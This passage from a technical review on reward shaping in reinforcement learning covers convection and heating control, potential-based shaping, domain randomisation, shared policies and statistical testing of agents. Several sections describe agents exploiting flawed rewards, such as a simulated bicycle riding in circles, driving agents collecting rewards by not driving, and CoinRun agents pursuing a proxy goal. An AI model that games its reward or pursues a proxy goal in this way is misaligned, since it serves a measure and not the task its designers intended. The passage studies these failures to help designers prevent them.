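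The other finding, which is more directly relevant to unseen conditions, is that the layout affected whether a reward function worked. With the food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted reward functions made the right policy optimal, but only 14 did with them in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for the reverse, 1 for being neither and −0.05 for being both. In the small grid, the food is three steps from the water in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest. The animal becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step, so it reaches the food before becoming thirsty on 73% of the short trips but only 39% of the long ones. In the hardest layout, the best policy for this reward is to stay by the water and go hungry. The task reward would have made the right policy optimal in both layouts.

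Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to how the experts thought about rewards. Most of the experts (83%) rated how good each situation was in itself, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The additive cell-distance term in the convection studies also scores individual situations. Straat and colleagues used it only with PPO, so its benefit may not carry over to other algorithms.

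### Imitating the reference instead of doing the task

Designers of walking robots often reward an agent for staying close to references such as motion-capture recordings of dogs or typical human postures. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) warn that a policy can overfit to such references at the expense of the task. They tested this with simpler references on a simulated humanoid that had to run and turn at commanded speeds.

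The baseline reward covered speed, smooth movement and low effort. The researchers added three terms, which favoured an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs. They tested these terms both as additive rewards and as potential-based ones. They trained ten agents with each version and ten on the baseline alone, and compared them all on the baseline reward.

Average performance was similar, though the potential-based agents did slightly better and learned slightly faster than the rest, and the additive agents did slightly worse than the baseline. Results varied less from run to run with potential-based shaping (variance 0.95) than with additive shaping (1.91) or the baseline (2.03). The additive agents soon collected almost all the extra reward and held their bodies at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the reference height, while the potential-based agents settled at 0.639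 metres.

Potential-based and additive shaping differed most when the researchers varied the weight of each term from a tenth of its normal value to ten times that value. The change hardly affected potential-based agents, but agents with large additive weights matched the reference and ran worse. The upright-torso term did the most damage, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

The researchers found training unstable with the theorem's formula, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward, without the discount factor, while PPO kept its own discount factor of 0.99. As a result, the shaping rewards no longer cancel exactly. Apart from a constant, the remainder is equivalent to the additive term at 1% of its weight. Even at ten times its normal weight, the potential-based version therefore changes the best policy no more than the additive version does at a tenth of its normal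 weight. This probably explains much of the potential-based version's robustness.

The domain knowledge was still useful. Agents trained on the baseline reward ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. The average reward had hidden the problem, because the baseline agents scored slightly higher than the agents trained with additive shaping. All agents trained with random pushes and varying friction, but Jeon and colleagues did not test them outside those conditions.

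### Circling bicycles and misplaced coins

In the best-known failure of shaping, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Suppose the goal is a kilometre away and each metre closer earns 1 point, so riding straight there earns 1,000 points. A lap with a radius of 30 metres earns about 60 points on the half that approaches the goal and loses nothing on the other half, so circling earns more after 17 laps. Ng and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to rewards that are not potential-based. A potential-based reward would subtract those 60 points on the half of the lap that moves away from the goal.

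A designer can see a bicycle going in circles during training, but a proxy, a goal that tends to accompany the real one, is harder to notice if it serves the task throughout training and stops doing so afterwards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using PPO in CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, barely more than a baseline agent's 55.5%, and did not seek it out.

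The reward in this game was correct, and running to the right earned nothing by itself. Leaving out domain-informed terms, or using only potential-based ones, therefore does not protect against learning a proxy. Varying the levels helped. Langosco and colleagues' agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

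Shaping can add to the danger because it rewards a proxy directly. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest it learned this habit partly because keys turn up more often than rewards. A designer who added a small bonus for each key would probably strengthen the habit, and the bonus would look like good shaping as long as keys were scarce.

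The heater's shaping reward carries the same risk. An agent that has learned from it to warm the floor before dawn may keep doing so in the room with the thin wooden floor.

### Why similar terms can help or harm

The cell-distance term resembles Roach's speed reward at a red light, since both give a reward for every step spent in a certain state, without limit. But merged convection cells usually carry less heat, so an agent that collects the extra reward is also doing its task, unlike a car waiting at a green light. The same term can therefore help under some conditions and not others. At Rayleigh numbers where merging brought little benefit, or in a layer that already held a single cell, the agent would earn the bonus without doing much to reduce heat transfer.

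Whether a reward does harm can also depend on how each episode starts. Jaeger and colleagues also trained agents in nuPlan, a simulator based on recordings of real traffic, where the score is partly a weighted sum of progress, safe distances, speed and comfort. When they added these terms in the reward, with the same weights, instead of multiplying them, the score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 in recorded traffic and from 90.6 to 93.1 in traffic that reacts to the car. They also doubled the training to a billion steps, which may account for part of the gain. In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same kind of reward made agents worse, because they could collect the rewards for speed, comfort and safety by not driving. In nuPlan, each episode starts with the car moving at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so the agent cannot stay parked.

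Detailed rewards may also be more practical when training is short. With 10 million steps and the usual mini-batch of 256, Roach's reward outperformed the simpler one by 13 points, and Zhang and colleagues report that its speed term helped training substantially. A run of that size took about 22 hours on one graphics processor, while the 300-million-step run took a week on eight. The convection agents in the April 2025 study had only 400,000 actions each. For a designer with a slow simulator and a small budget, an imperfect detailed reward may be more useful than a cleaner one that the agent has no time to learn from.

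## Can varied training or built-in symmetry do the same job?

Varied training and built-in symmetry can do part of the job of reward shaping, because they let a designer put knowledge about a problem into the training conditions or the controller's structure instead of the reward. Varied training prepares a controller for changes in the physics, and built-in symmetry lets it handle, without further learning, a flow that has moved sideways. Neither method supplies the knowledge that one convection cell is better than two, although several agents have learned this without a reward for merging cells.

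### Training on many versions of the problem

Domain randomisation trains one agent on many randomly varied versions of its environment. For the heater, the designer would choose a range for each property that differs between rooms, such as insulation, floor thickness and boiler power. Before every episode, the simulator would draw a value from each range and keep it until the episode ends. PPO would then update the policy with experience from many rooms, so behaviour that helps in one room and hurts in most others would lower the average reward.

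For varied training, the designer needs a simulator with adjustable parameters and a realistic idea of how conditions vary, but does not have to know what a good strategy looks like. Rewarding a floor temperature of 26 °C requires knowing part of the solution, but not how rooms differ.

In Boitel and Zhang's heating experiment, varied training reduced savings by only 3 percentage points in the original zone and raised them by 42 points in the other one. The loss can be larger when different conditions need different strategies. Suppose that warming the floor overnight saves 35% in rooms with thick floors but wastes 10% in rooms with thin ones, while short bursts save 12% in both. If the agent cannot tell the rooms apart, warming the floor overnight is better on average only when at least 49% of the training rooms have thick floors. With fewer, the agent would use short bursts everywhere,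 saving 12% instead of 35% in rooms with thick floors. An agent that receives the floor thickness as an input, or remembers how quickly the room cooled, could use each strategy where it works better.

Harder conditions also take longer to simulate. Becktepe and colleagues measured about 1.3 seconds per control step for convection at a Rayleigh number of 10⁴ and 2.3 seconds at 10⁵. The April 2025 convection study used 400,000 actions for training, which at those speeds would take about 140 hours at 10⁴ and 250 hours at 10⁵.

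The convection agents already had some variety in training, since each saw 20 starting flows. The benchmark by Becktepe and colleagues goes a little further by disturbing each starting flow at random and letting it run for a random time before the agent takes over. But neither convection study reports an agent trained at several Rayleigh numbers at once. Such an agent might not need the cell-distance term. It could discover merging at 10⁴, where the task reward is enough, and practise it at 10⁵ in the same training run. This seems plausible because the uninformed agent that learned merging at 10⁴ could already do it at 10⁵.

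### One policy for every heater

If the whole flow moves sideways by one heater position, the correct heating pattern moves the same distance. The network in the two convection studies has to learn this rule separately for each position.

Vignon and colleagues built the rule into their controller. Each of their ten heaters has its own agent, and all the agents use the same network. Before an agent acts, the program rearranges the sensor readings so that those above the agent's heater are in the middle of the list. The network then outputs a single temperature. The simulation advances once all ten agents have chosen.

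Suppose a plume is sinking above heater 3, and agent 3 responds by heating. If the same flow appears four heaters further along, agent 7 receives the same list that agent 3 did, so it responds the same way. The controller therefore has no generalisation gap for shifts by a whole number of heaters. A shift by half a heater still produces a new list, so the network has to interpolate.

At a Rayleigh number of 10⁴, starting flows differ mainly in the position of the cells, so the shared policy can handle most of the variation without being trained on it. But raising the Rayleigh number is not a shift in position, so the symmetry does not guarantee that the policy will work at higher values.

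Sharing a policy also produces more training data. Each simulated episode gives ten sequences of experience, one per heater, so 350 episodes provide 3,500 sequences. Vignon and colleagues updated the shared policy after every 20 sequences, or two episodes, which makes 175 updates. They updated the single agent after every 20 episodes, so it got only 17 updates. The shared policy reduced Nu by 22.7%, compared with 5.1% for the single agent, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the symmetry because the single agent also had about a tenth as many updates.

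The reward also differed slightly. Each of the ten agents was rewarded mainly for heat transport in the whole layer, but about a tenth of its reward depended on heat transport above its own heater. This local part helps an agent recognise the effect of its own actions. It is a mild form of shaping but contains no information about merging.

A shared policy can also control a wider layer, because the designer only has to add more copies of the agent, whereas a single network with 12 outputs could not control 24 heaters. Vasanth, Rabault and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for the control of three-dimensional Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, trained a shared policy that reduced convection by 23.5% at a Rayleigh number of 500 and by 8.7% at 750. It also worked in a larger layer without retraining.

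Convection also has a mirror symmetry, so if the flow is reversed left to right, the heating pattern should be reversed too. Jeon, Rabault and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced deep-reinforcement-learning methods for flow control*, built such symmetries into the shared network. This halved the training time and made results more consistent between runs.

### Identical agents and identical cells

Strict symmetry can hinder merging. If two identical cells are exactly half a layer apart, two heaters that are also half a layer apart receive the same readings, so a shared policy without random exploration sets them to the same temperature. The cells then stay identical, but merging requires the controller to treat them differently. The trained controller of Vignon and colleagues did merge the cells without exploration noise, presumably because small irregularities in the flow made the cells differ.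 The time these irregularities needed to grow may be one reason why this controller took about twice as long as the single agent in the April 2025 study.

Jeon and colleagues addressed this kind of constraint with positional encoding, a technique from language models that adds information about each agent's location to its input. Agents with identical surroundings can then act differently. The encoding lowered the minimum Nu further and made training more stable, but it removed some of the exact symmetry, because a shifted flow no longer produces the same inputs.

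### Comparing 22.7% with 33%

The single agent in HammerLabML's April 2025 study reduced Nu by 33% at the same Rayleigh number, without any shaping. Much of its lead over the shared policy's 22.7% comes from different definitions of Nu. Vignon and colleagues count all the heat that crosses the layer, including what would cross by conduction if the fluid stood still, while the April 2025 study counts only the heat carried by the moving fluid. Conduction would add 1 to the study's values, and no controller can reduce that part because the average heater temperature is fixed. With conduction included, Nu falls from 4.9 to 3.6 rather than from 3.9 to 2.6, so the reduction is 27%.

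The table compares the controllers on the same basis. It also includes two controllers from the June 2026 study by Cavallazzi and colleagues, which measured total heat as well.

| Controller at Ra = 10⁴, no reward for merging | Simulated training episodes | Reduction in total heat transport |
|---|---|---|
| One agent (Vignon and colleagues) | 350 | 5% |
| Ten agents, shared policy (Vignon and colleagues) | 350 | 23% |
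| One agent (HammerLabML) | 2,000 | 27% |
| One agent, convolutional network (Cavallazzi and colleagues) | 350 | 17% |
| Ten agents, shared convolutional network (Cavallazzi and colleagues) | 350 | 26% |

The remaining difference of about four points could easily come from training time. The April 2025 agent trained for almost six times as many episodes as the shared policy and had 100 policy updates, compared with 17 for the single agent that failed. The groups also average Nu over different parts of an episode, so small differences in the table mean little.

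The April 2025 study instead attributes its better result to the greater expressiveness of a single agent, which can follow a different rule for each heater, and describes single-agent control as an upper bound on what shared policies can achieve. The ten agents of Cavallazzi and colleagues came within a point of that supposed bound using about a sixth as many episodes, so expressiveness is probably not the main reason for the better result.

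Becktepe and colleagues provide the fairest comparison because they tested single agents and shared policies on the same unseen starting flows, using only the task reward. The Rayleigh numbers below are again converted.

| Reduction in Nu on test flows | Ra = 10⁴ | Ra = 5×10⁴ | Ra = 10⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one agent | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| PPO, shared policy | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| SAC, one agent | 15% | 18% | 14% |
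| SAC, shared policy | 12% | 6% | −1% |

Sharing a policy helped PPO slightly at 10⁴ and didn't help either algorithm at the higher values. At 10⁵, where the domain-informed term changed the strategy most clearly, the shared policies achieved almost nothing. The researchers trained only briefly and used standard settings. Even so, a policy can evidently respond correctly to shifted flows and still perform poorly.

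### Networks with local vision and memory

Cavallazzi and colleagues built their knowledge into the network's design. They used convolutional networks and gave some agents a memory, which carries a summary of past observations from one action to the next. Heat from the plate takes time to affect the flow, so an agent cannot tell from a single snapshot whether its own earlier action caused a change.

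They trained four kinds of controller, using one agent or ten, with and without memory. In the ten-agent versions, each agent saw only its own section of the layer and the two next to it. The reward was 2.67 minus Nu, with a small local contribution in the ten-agent versions. All four controllers merged cells, although the reward contained no term for merging.

However, they also received other guidance, because the training objective penalised large heater adjustments and abrupt differences between neighbouring heaters or successive actions. These penalties encode knowledge about practical heating patterns and, like an additive reward term, can change which policy training favours. Making either of the two smoothness penalties ten times stronger or weaker had little effect, leaving Nu late in the episode between 1.85 and 1.91, well within the variation between training runs.

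Memory made learning faster but did not improve the final result. The ten agents reached a late-episode Nu of 1.9 after 49 training episodes with memory and after 147 without it. Over three training runs, the median final value was 1.87 with memory and 1.80 without. Giving the network the last four observations instead increased the training needed to reach 1.9 to 305 episodes, and a larger network without memory never reached it.

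These controllers were not tested in unseen conditions, since training and evaluation started from the same flow. Cavallazzi and colleagues expect the general conclusion to hold in chaotic flow, but with smaller reductions, because the reward becomes a noisy measure of the heaters' effect. The uninformed agent in the April 2025 study also merged cells at 10⁴, so the new network design has not yet been tested in the conditions where shaping seemed to matter.

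Unlike the cell-distance term, the design is not tied to a single flow pattern. The researchers took the ten-agent version with memory, reduced it to eight agents, and retrained it for the opposite goal, increasing heat transport, in a fluid where heat and salt both drive the motion. It increased heat transport by 19.1% in this setting, where a reward for merging cells would not have helped.

### Practising in easier conditions

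Training a controller in the conditions it will face is not always best. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) compared agents trained in a normal game with agents trained in a noisy version, and tested both in the noisy version. The name refers to a tennis player who practises indoors for a windy outdoor match.

The researchers built 60 variants of three simple video games: 33 of PacMan, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. For each game, the program lists every possible state and the probability of moving from one to another. Before each noisy game, it draws a random number δ for each transition from a bell curve centred on zero, and calculates

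new probability = (n·p + δ) / (n + sum of all δ)

where p is the original probability and n is the number of states. Game pieces can then occasionally jump to places that the rules do not allow. If negative values count as zero for impossible moves, a standard deviation of 0.1 makes such jumps happen about 4% of the time, and a standard deviation of 0.5 about 17%. Because the program draws new noise before each game, training in noise is itself a kind of domain randomisation.

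The agents used Q-learning or the related method SARSA and stored their estimates in a table. They trained for 1,000 games, and the researchers averaged the results of 500 agents. In many variants, agents trained without noise scored higher when tested with noise than agents trained with it. The effect appeared in all three games and at both noise levels. It also appeared when the change was more meaningful than added noise. Agents trained against randomly moving PacMan ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ones.

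There were exceptions, including one PacMan layout where training in the test conditions worked better. Agents trained without noise tended to lose when the two groups had explored different situations and actions. The correlation between this difference in exploration and the difference in reward was modest, at 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. (Both should be negative by the paper's own definition, so the paper probably subtracts the rewards in the opposite order.)

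The most likely explanation is that noise slows learning. With unlimited training and enough exploration, Q-learning finds the best policy for the game it trains on, so agents trained in noise should eventually match or outperform those trained without it. With only 1,000 games, a clearer signal can help more than training in the exact test conditions. Bono and colleagues say it remains open whether their conclusions extend to neural-network agents and real environments.

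Straat and colleagues explain their transfer from a Rayleigh number of 10⁵ to 10⁶ in much the same way. But the designer has to know that the same strategy works in both settings. The cylinder controllers trained at a Reynolds number of 100 did especially badly at 250 and 500, even though the flow at 100 is simpler.

### Alternatives to shaping and additions to it

The most direct alternatives to shaping are other ways of finding a better strategy, such as easier training conditions or an algorithm that makes better use of the simulator. Becktepe and colleagues also tested Differentiable Predictive Control, which uses the simulator's equations to calculate how small changes to the policy would affect the reward over the next 40 control steps. With the task reward alone, it reduced Nu by 25%, 21% and 16% at the three Rayleigh numbers in the table above, more than PPO did at each. The designer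 doesn't need to know about cells, but does need a simulator that can supply these derivatives, which most flow simulators cannot.

Built-in symmetry mainly complements shaping, because it solves a different problem. The cell-distance term has the same value for a flow and its shifted copy, so a designer could give it to every agent in a shared-policy controller without breaking the symmetry. The shared policy would handle new positions, while the term would encourage merging. The term might also help with the tie between identical cells, since it rewards the agents as soon as one cell moves towards the other.

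Varied training can replace shaping or support it. If one training condition makes the better strategy easy to discover, the designer may not need shaping. If all the conditions are difficult, more variety could make learning even harder, and shaping becomes more useful. Designers can also combine shaping with easier training, as with the convection agent that merged cells consistently at 10⁶ after training with the domain-informed reward at 10⁵.

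Direct comparisons are rare. In the GERS experiments, a searched reward and domain randomisation each did better on two of four robot tasks, but the searched reward contained little domain knowledge. None of the convection studies compared the cell-distance term with varied physics or a shared policy under the same algorithm and training budget. The 33% reduction does not provide that comparison, because the agent that achieved it had no shaping either.

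## How should a domain-informed reward be built and tested?

An engineer can build a domain-informed reward term around one measurable quantity that reflects a good strategy, and should judge the resulting agents by the task reward alone. Showing that the domain knowledge in the term caused an improvement requires several comparison rewards. It also requires several trained agents for each reward, because agents trained on the same reward can differ widely by chance.

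### Choosing the quantity

The quantity used in the reward should describe the state that a good strategy produces, such as the distance between convection cells, rather than the actions that lead there, because the right actions may change with the conditions even when the goal does not. This quantity only has to be measurable in the training simulator.

The engineer can check the idea behind a reward before training anything. For convection, the engineer can start a simulation from a flow that already has one cell and measure its Nusselt number (Nu). If one cell carries no less heat than two, a reward for merging cells is pointless. The engineer should repeat the check in each regime where the controller has to work, except any reserved for the final test. Counting the flows that settle into one cell without control is also useful, because the agent would earn the reward in those cases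 without doing anything.

The measurement can also fail, as cell counting may in turbulent flow. Comparing the program's output with a person's labels for a few dozen flows would reveal such failures.

For the heater, floor temperature is a poor measure of stored heat in a room with a thin wooden floor. A better quantity might be the number of hours the room would stay above 20 °C with the boiler off, which the simulator can calculate by running forward from the current state. A warm concrete floor might give eight hours and a warm wooden floor just one, so the agent would earn little reward for heating a floor that stores little heat.

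### Setting and fading the weight

In the additive mixture, raising the domain-informed term by 1 has the same effect as raising the task reward by α/(1 − α). At α = 0.25, moving the heater's floor one degree closer to 26 °C is worth 0.033 in task reward. The agent will therefore accept extra costs of up to 3.3% of the thermostat's cost for each degree, and the engineer can judge whether a degree is worth that much.

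The convection numbers at a Rayleigh number (Ra) of 10⁴ show why no single weight may be right. Heating between two cells earns a task reward of 0.21. Suppose that Nu returns to its uncontrolled value while the cells are half merged, so the task reward there is 0. The half-merged state then earns more per step than the two-cell strategy only if

0.5·α > 0.21·(1 − α), or α > 0.30

But a complete merge that did nothing to reduce heat transport would also beat the two-cell strategy if

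α > 0.21·(1 − α), or α > 0.17

Any weight large enough to reward the halfway point immediately therefore also rewards a useless merge. A weight below 0.30 can be enough for an agent with a long horizon, because its return also includes the rewards that follow the merge. One solution is to start with a high weight and reduce it once the agents merge cells reliably.

Fading suits a term meant to help the agent discover a strategy. It is less suited to a term meant to stop the agent from learning an overfitted policy, because the task reward may favour that policy again once the term is gone. Bahrpeyma found no general theory of how fast a shaping signal should change, so the engineer has to find the speed by experiment.

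### Potential-based terms in practice

Potential-based shaping is the safer choice if the task reward covers the whole goal and the training conditions are varied. If there are few training conditions and a shortcut might earn the most reward in them, the shaping term has to be additive.

A potential also needs a suitable offset. Müller and Kudenko tested this with DQN agents on Mountain Car, where the agent must rock a weak car back and forth to climb a hill and loses 1 point per step. Their potential was based on the car's speed, and they shifted it so that every step before the last earned a fixed extra amount. Only shifts worth 0 or 1 point per step produced agents that reliably solved the task, and 1 worked best because it cancels the loss. In Cart Pole, where each step earns 1 point, shifts of 0 or below made learning faster, but agents with positive shifts performed very poorly.

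The offset can cause problems at a time limit, because the potential must be set to zero there. In a grid world with a reward of −1 per step, raising a large negative potential to zero gave the agent a large bonus, and some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier run had been cut off. Convection episodes also end at a time limit, so the engineer should check what the agent earns on the last step.

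If the weight w of a potential changes at every step, the shaping reward has to be

γ·w_next·Φ(s′) − w_now·Φ(s)

and not w_now·[γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)]. Suppose the potential rises from 0 to 1 on one step and falls back to 0 on the next, while the weight drops from 1 to 0.5 between the two steps. With γ = 0.99, the second formula pays 0.99 and takes back only 0.495 after discounting, so the agent profits from going nowhere. The first formula pays 0.495 and takes back 0.495. It is simpler still to change the weight only between episodes, as long as the algorithm does not reuse old data.

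### How normalisation and stored data can undo the guarantee

Many PPO programs divide each reward by a running estimate of how much returns vary. This can break the cancellation that potential-based shaping depends on. If the agent earns 1 point for merging the cells while the divisor is 1, and loses 1 point for splitting them after the divisor has risen to 2, it keeps half a point. The divisor usually changes slowly, so the effect should be largest early in training. A large shaping term also raises the divisor, which shrinks the task reward. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the two parts separately and, where appropriate, normalising them separately. For a potential-based term, a fixed divisor chosen from trial runs is safer than a running one.

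Stored data cause a different problem, because SAC reuses old steps, whereas PPO discards its experience after each round. Suppose a stored step went from a potential of 0.4 to 0.5, and the designer has since doubled the potential. The table shows the shaping reward for that step and for the reverse step, with γ = 0.99.

| Potentials used | Step forward | Step back |
|---|---|---|
| Both old | 0.095 | −0.104 |
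| Both new | 0.190 | −0.208 |
| Old for the first state, new for the second | 0.590 | 0.292 |

In the last row, the agent earns a reward in both directions and could go back and forth forever. Using two old or two new values avoids this error, but Bahrpeyma points out that neither gives the agent a stable target. Old values mix rewards from many versions of the potential, while new values change all the stored rewards at every update. Keeping the potential fixed is the safest choice with SAC. For an additive term with a fading weight, the program can store the task reward and the term separately and combine them with the current weight when it reuses the step.

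### Five groups of agents

If agents trained with the cell-distance term earn more task reward than uninformed agents, the knowledge in the term might be the cause, but there are other explanations. Each comparison group below tests one of them.

| Agents trained on | Explanation that the group tests |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | The algorithm would have found the strategy anyway |
| Task reward plus the domain-informed term | (the agents under test) |
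| The same term in potential-based form | The term helped only by changing which policy is best |
| Task reward plus an irrelevant term | Any extra reward signal would have helped |
| Task reward alone, with equal computation and selection | More training, more tuning or a luckier choice of agent caused the gain |

If the potential-based agents do as well as the domain-informed ones, the benefit did not depend on changing the best policy. If they do worse, the result is harder to interpret, because the scale or offset may have been wrong. The engineer should therefore spend as much effort tuning the potential-based term as the additive one.

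The irrelevant term is necessary because even meaningless rewards can help, so an improvement from a plausible physical term may not come from the physics. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) added zero-mean random noise to every reward and gradually reduced it to nothing. PPO and SAC both improved on all nine simulated robot tasks, with both frequent and rare rewards. With frequent rewards, PPO's return on a four-legged robot rose from 187 to 713. They attribute the improvements to wider exploration, which helped agents escape local optima.

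For convection, a suitable irrelevant term would reward the agent for keeping the strongest updraught near a fixed point in the layer:

irrelevant term = 1 − d/π

where d is the distance from that point. Like the cell-distance term, it ranges from 0 to 1, pays at every step and responds to the heaters. But moving the whole flow sideways does not change Nu, so the term contains no useful advice. It might still distract the agent. If these agents do worse than uninformed ones, a fairer control would be to replay the values of the cell-distance term from another agent's episode, which this agent cannot influence.

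The last group matters because designers usually try several versions of a new term. If they train four agents and report the best, its score will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean by luck alone. The search for a reward in GERS had the same problem on a larger scale. Agents in the last group should therefore get the same number of training steps, settings to try and chances for selection as the domain-informed ones. A reward can also be fitted to one algorithm, so the engineer should repeat the main comparison with a second algorithm.

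Bahrpeyma recommends two further tests. If the shaping term's weight fades, a comparison with training runs that keep it constant shows whether the fading made a difference. Adding a deliberately misleading term, such as a reward for keeping cells apart, shows how much harm incorrect domain knowledge would do.

The engineer should record, for every agent, how many actions it needed to reach a set task reward, how often it merged the cells, and its task reward on training flows, new starting flows and new regimes. The engineer can then distinguish between faster learning, a changed strategy and a narrower generalisation gap.

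### One agent and twelve test flows

In this invented example, shaping has no effect. An engineer trains one uninformed agent and one domain-informed agent and tests both on the same 12 flows. The uninformed agent's task reward averages 0.16 and the domain-informed agent's 0.23. Each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 across flows, so the 95% interval for each average is ±0.013. The intervals are far apart, so the evidence for shaping looks strong.

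The engineer then trains four more agents on each reward, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the network's initial weights and the random choices made during training).

| Reward | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.196 |
| Shaped reward | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.204 |

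The difference between the means is 0.008, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.06. The first two agents differed, but not because of their rewards. Agents vary so much that two trained on the same reward would differ by at least 0.07 about 18% of the time. Running the first two on 1,200 flows would have made the intervals ten times narrower and made it seem more certain, wrongly, that the rewards caused the difference.

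The flows measure how well one particular agent works, while the seeds measure how much agents vary when the reward stays the same. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which tests agents in grid worlds, separates these sources of variation. If m agents all run on the same n flows, the variance of their mean score is

σ²_seed/m + σ²_flow/n + σ²_both/(m·n)

The first term comes from differences between agents and the second from differences in difficulty between flows. The third comes from differences in which flows each agent handles well, and includes any remaining noise. Adding flows does not change the first term, and adding agents does not change the second.

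A common mistake is to treat 5 agents on 12 flows as 60 independent results. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) shows that this divides the seeds' contribution to the variance by the number of tests per agent, here 12. Understating seed variation can change a conclusion. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of learning from household records, the interval for one effect ran from 0.0004 to 0.0075 when results were averaged over the training seeds. Including the variation between seeds widened it to −0.0031 to 0.0128, and the paper reports no effect.

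### Intervals from a few agents

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend calculating confidence intervals with a stratified bootstrap. This method randomly resamples each task's training runs, allowing repeats but keeping the number of runs the same, then calculates the overall score across tasks. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. In tests on 26 video games, this worked well with 10 runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with 3.

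The method is weaker for a single task, because a handful of runs gives a poor picture of all the agents that training could produce. For convection at one Rayleigh number, the simpler interval in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) may be better:

mean ± t·s/√n

where n is the number of agents, s is the standard deviation of their scores and t is a factor that allows for small samples. The half-width is 9 standard deviations with two agents, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. This formula assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, which is doubtful if some agents merge the cells and others never do, so the engineer should also publish every agent's score.

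Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This makes it resistant to outliers, but here it could hide important failures. If two of ten agents never learn to merge the cells, the interquartile mean excludes both. Agarwal and colleagues' performance profile, which shows the share of runs above each possible score, would keep those failures visible.

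Results from a few seeds can also agree by chance. *CRAX* (2026) trained each of its algorithms with 20 seeds on eight simulated tasks. The half-width of the 95% interval fell from about 90% of the mean score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first runs happened to be similar.

Smaller effects take more agents to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that detecting a difference equal to the standard deviation between seeds takes 16 runs per group, and that halving the difference quadruples the number. In the invented example, the standard deviation is about 0.037, so detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 9 agents per reward, and detecting a difference of 0.02 would take more than 50.

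Training ten agents in each of the five groups would require 50 runs. At roughly 250 hours per run for Ra = 10⁵, the experiment would take more than ten days even with all of them running in parallel. An engineer with less computing power could give the uninformed agents equal computation and selection from the start, which would remove the need for one group.

Using the same test flows for every group also helps, because an unusually difficult flow then affects all the groups. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that using the same seeds makes the comparison more precise if a seed that is good for one group tends to be good for the other. When each agent runs on the same tests, the bootstrap should resample agents and tests separately, as in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026). That study had only three seeds, so it relied mainly on whether the effect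 had the same direction for each seed.

### Keeping the test regime out of the design

To test whether agents trained at Ra = 10⁵ work at 10⁶, the engineer should use validation flows at 10⁵ to choose the weight, the peak detector and the saved version of each agent. Validation flows at 10⁶, even new ones, would reveal which policies work in that regime. If scores at 10⁶ varied as much as in the invented example, choosing the best of ten agents by its score there would raise the reported result by about 0.06, even if the reward had no effect.

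Selecting by the best score can also mislead within one regime. Agarwal and colleagues found that some published gains in video games came largely from reporting the highest score during training instead of the final score. Using separate flows for validation and testing, as in the convection studies, avoids this if the engineer applies the same selection rule to every group.

The reward term can also carry information about the test regime. If the engineer designed it after seeing that merged cells reduce heat transport at 10⁶, the domain-informed agents have an indirect advantage over the uninformed ones. Using such knowledge is sensible in practice, but success at 10⁶ would then show only that knowledge of a regime helps in that regime. A stricter test would use a regime that did not influence the term's design, such as a wider layer that starts with three cells. The engineer should choose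 that regime in advance and run the finished agents there only once.
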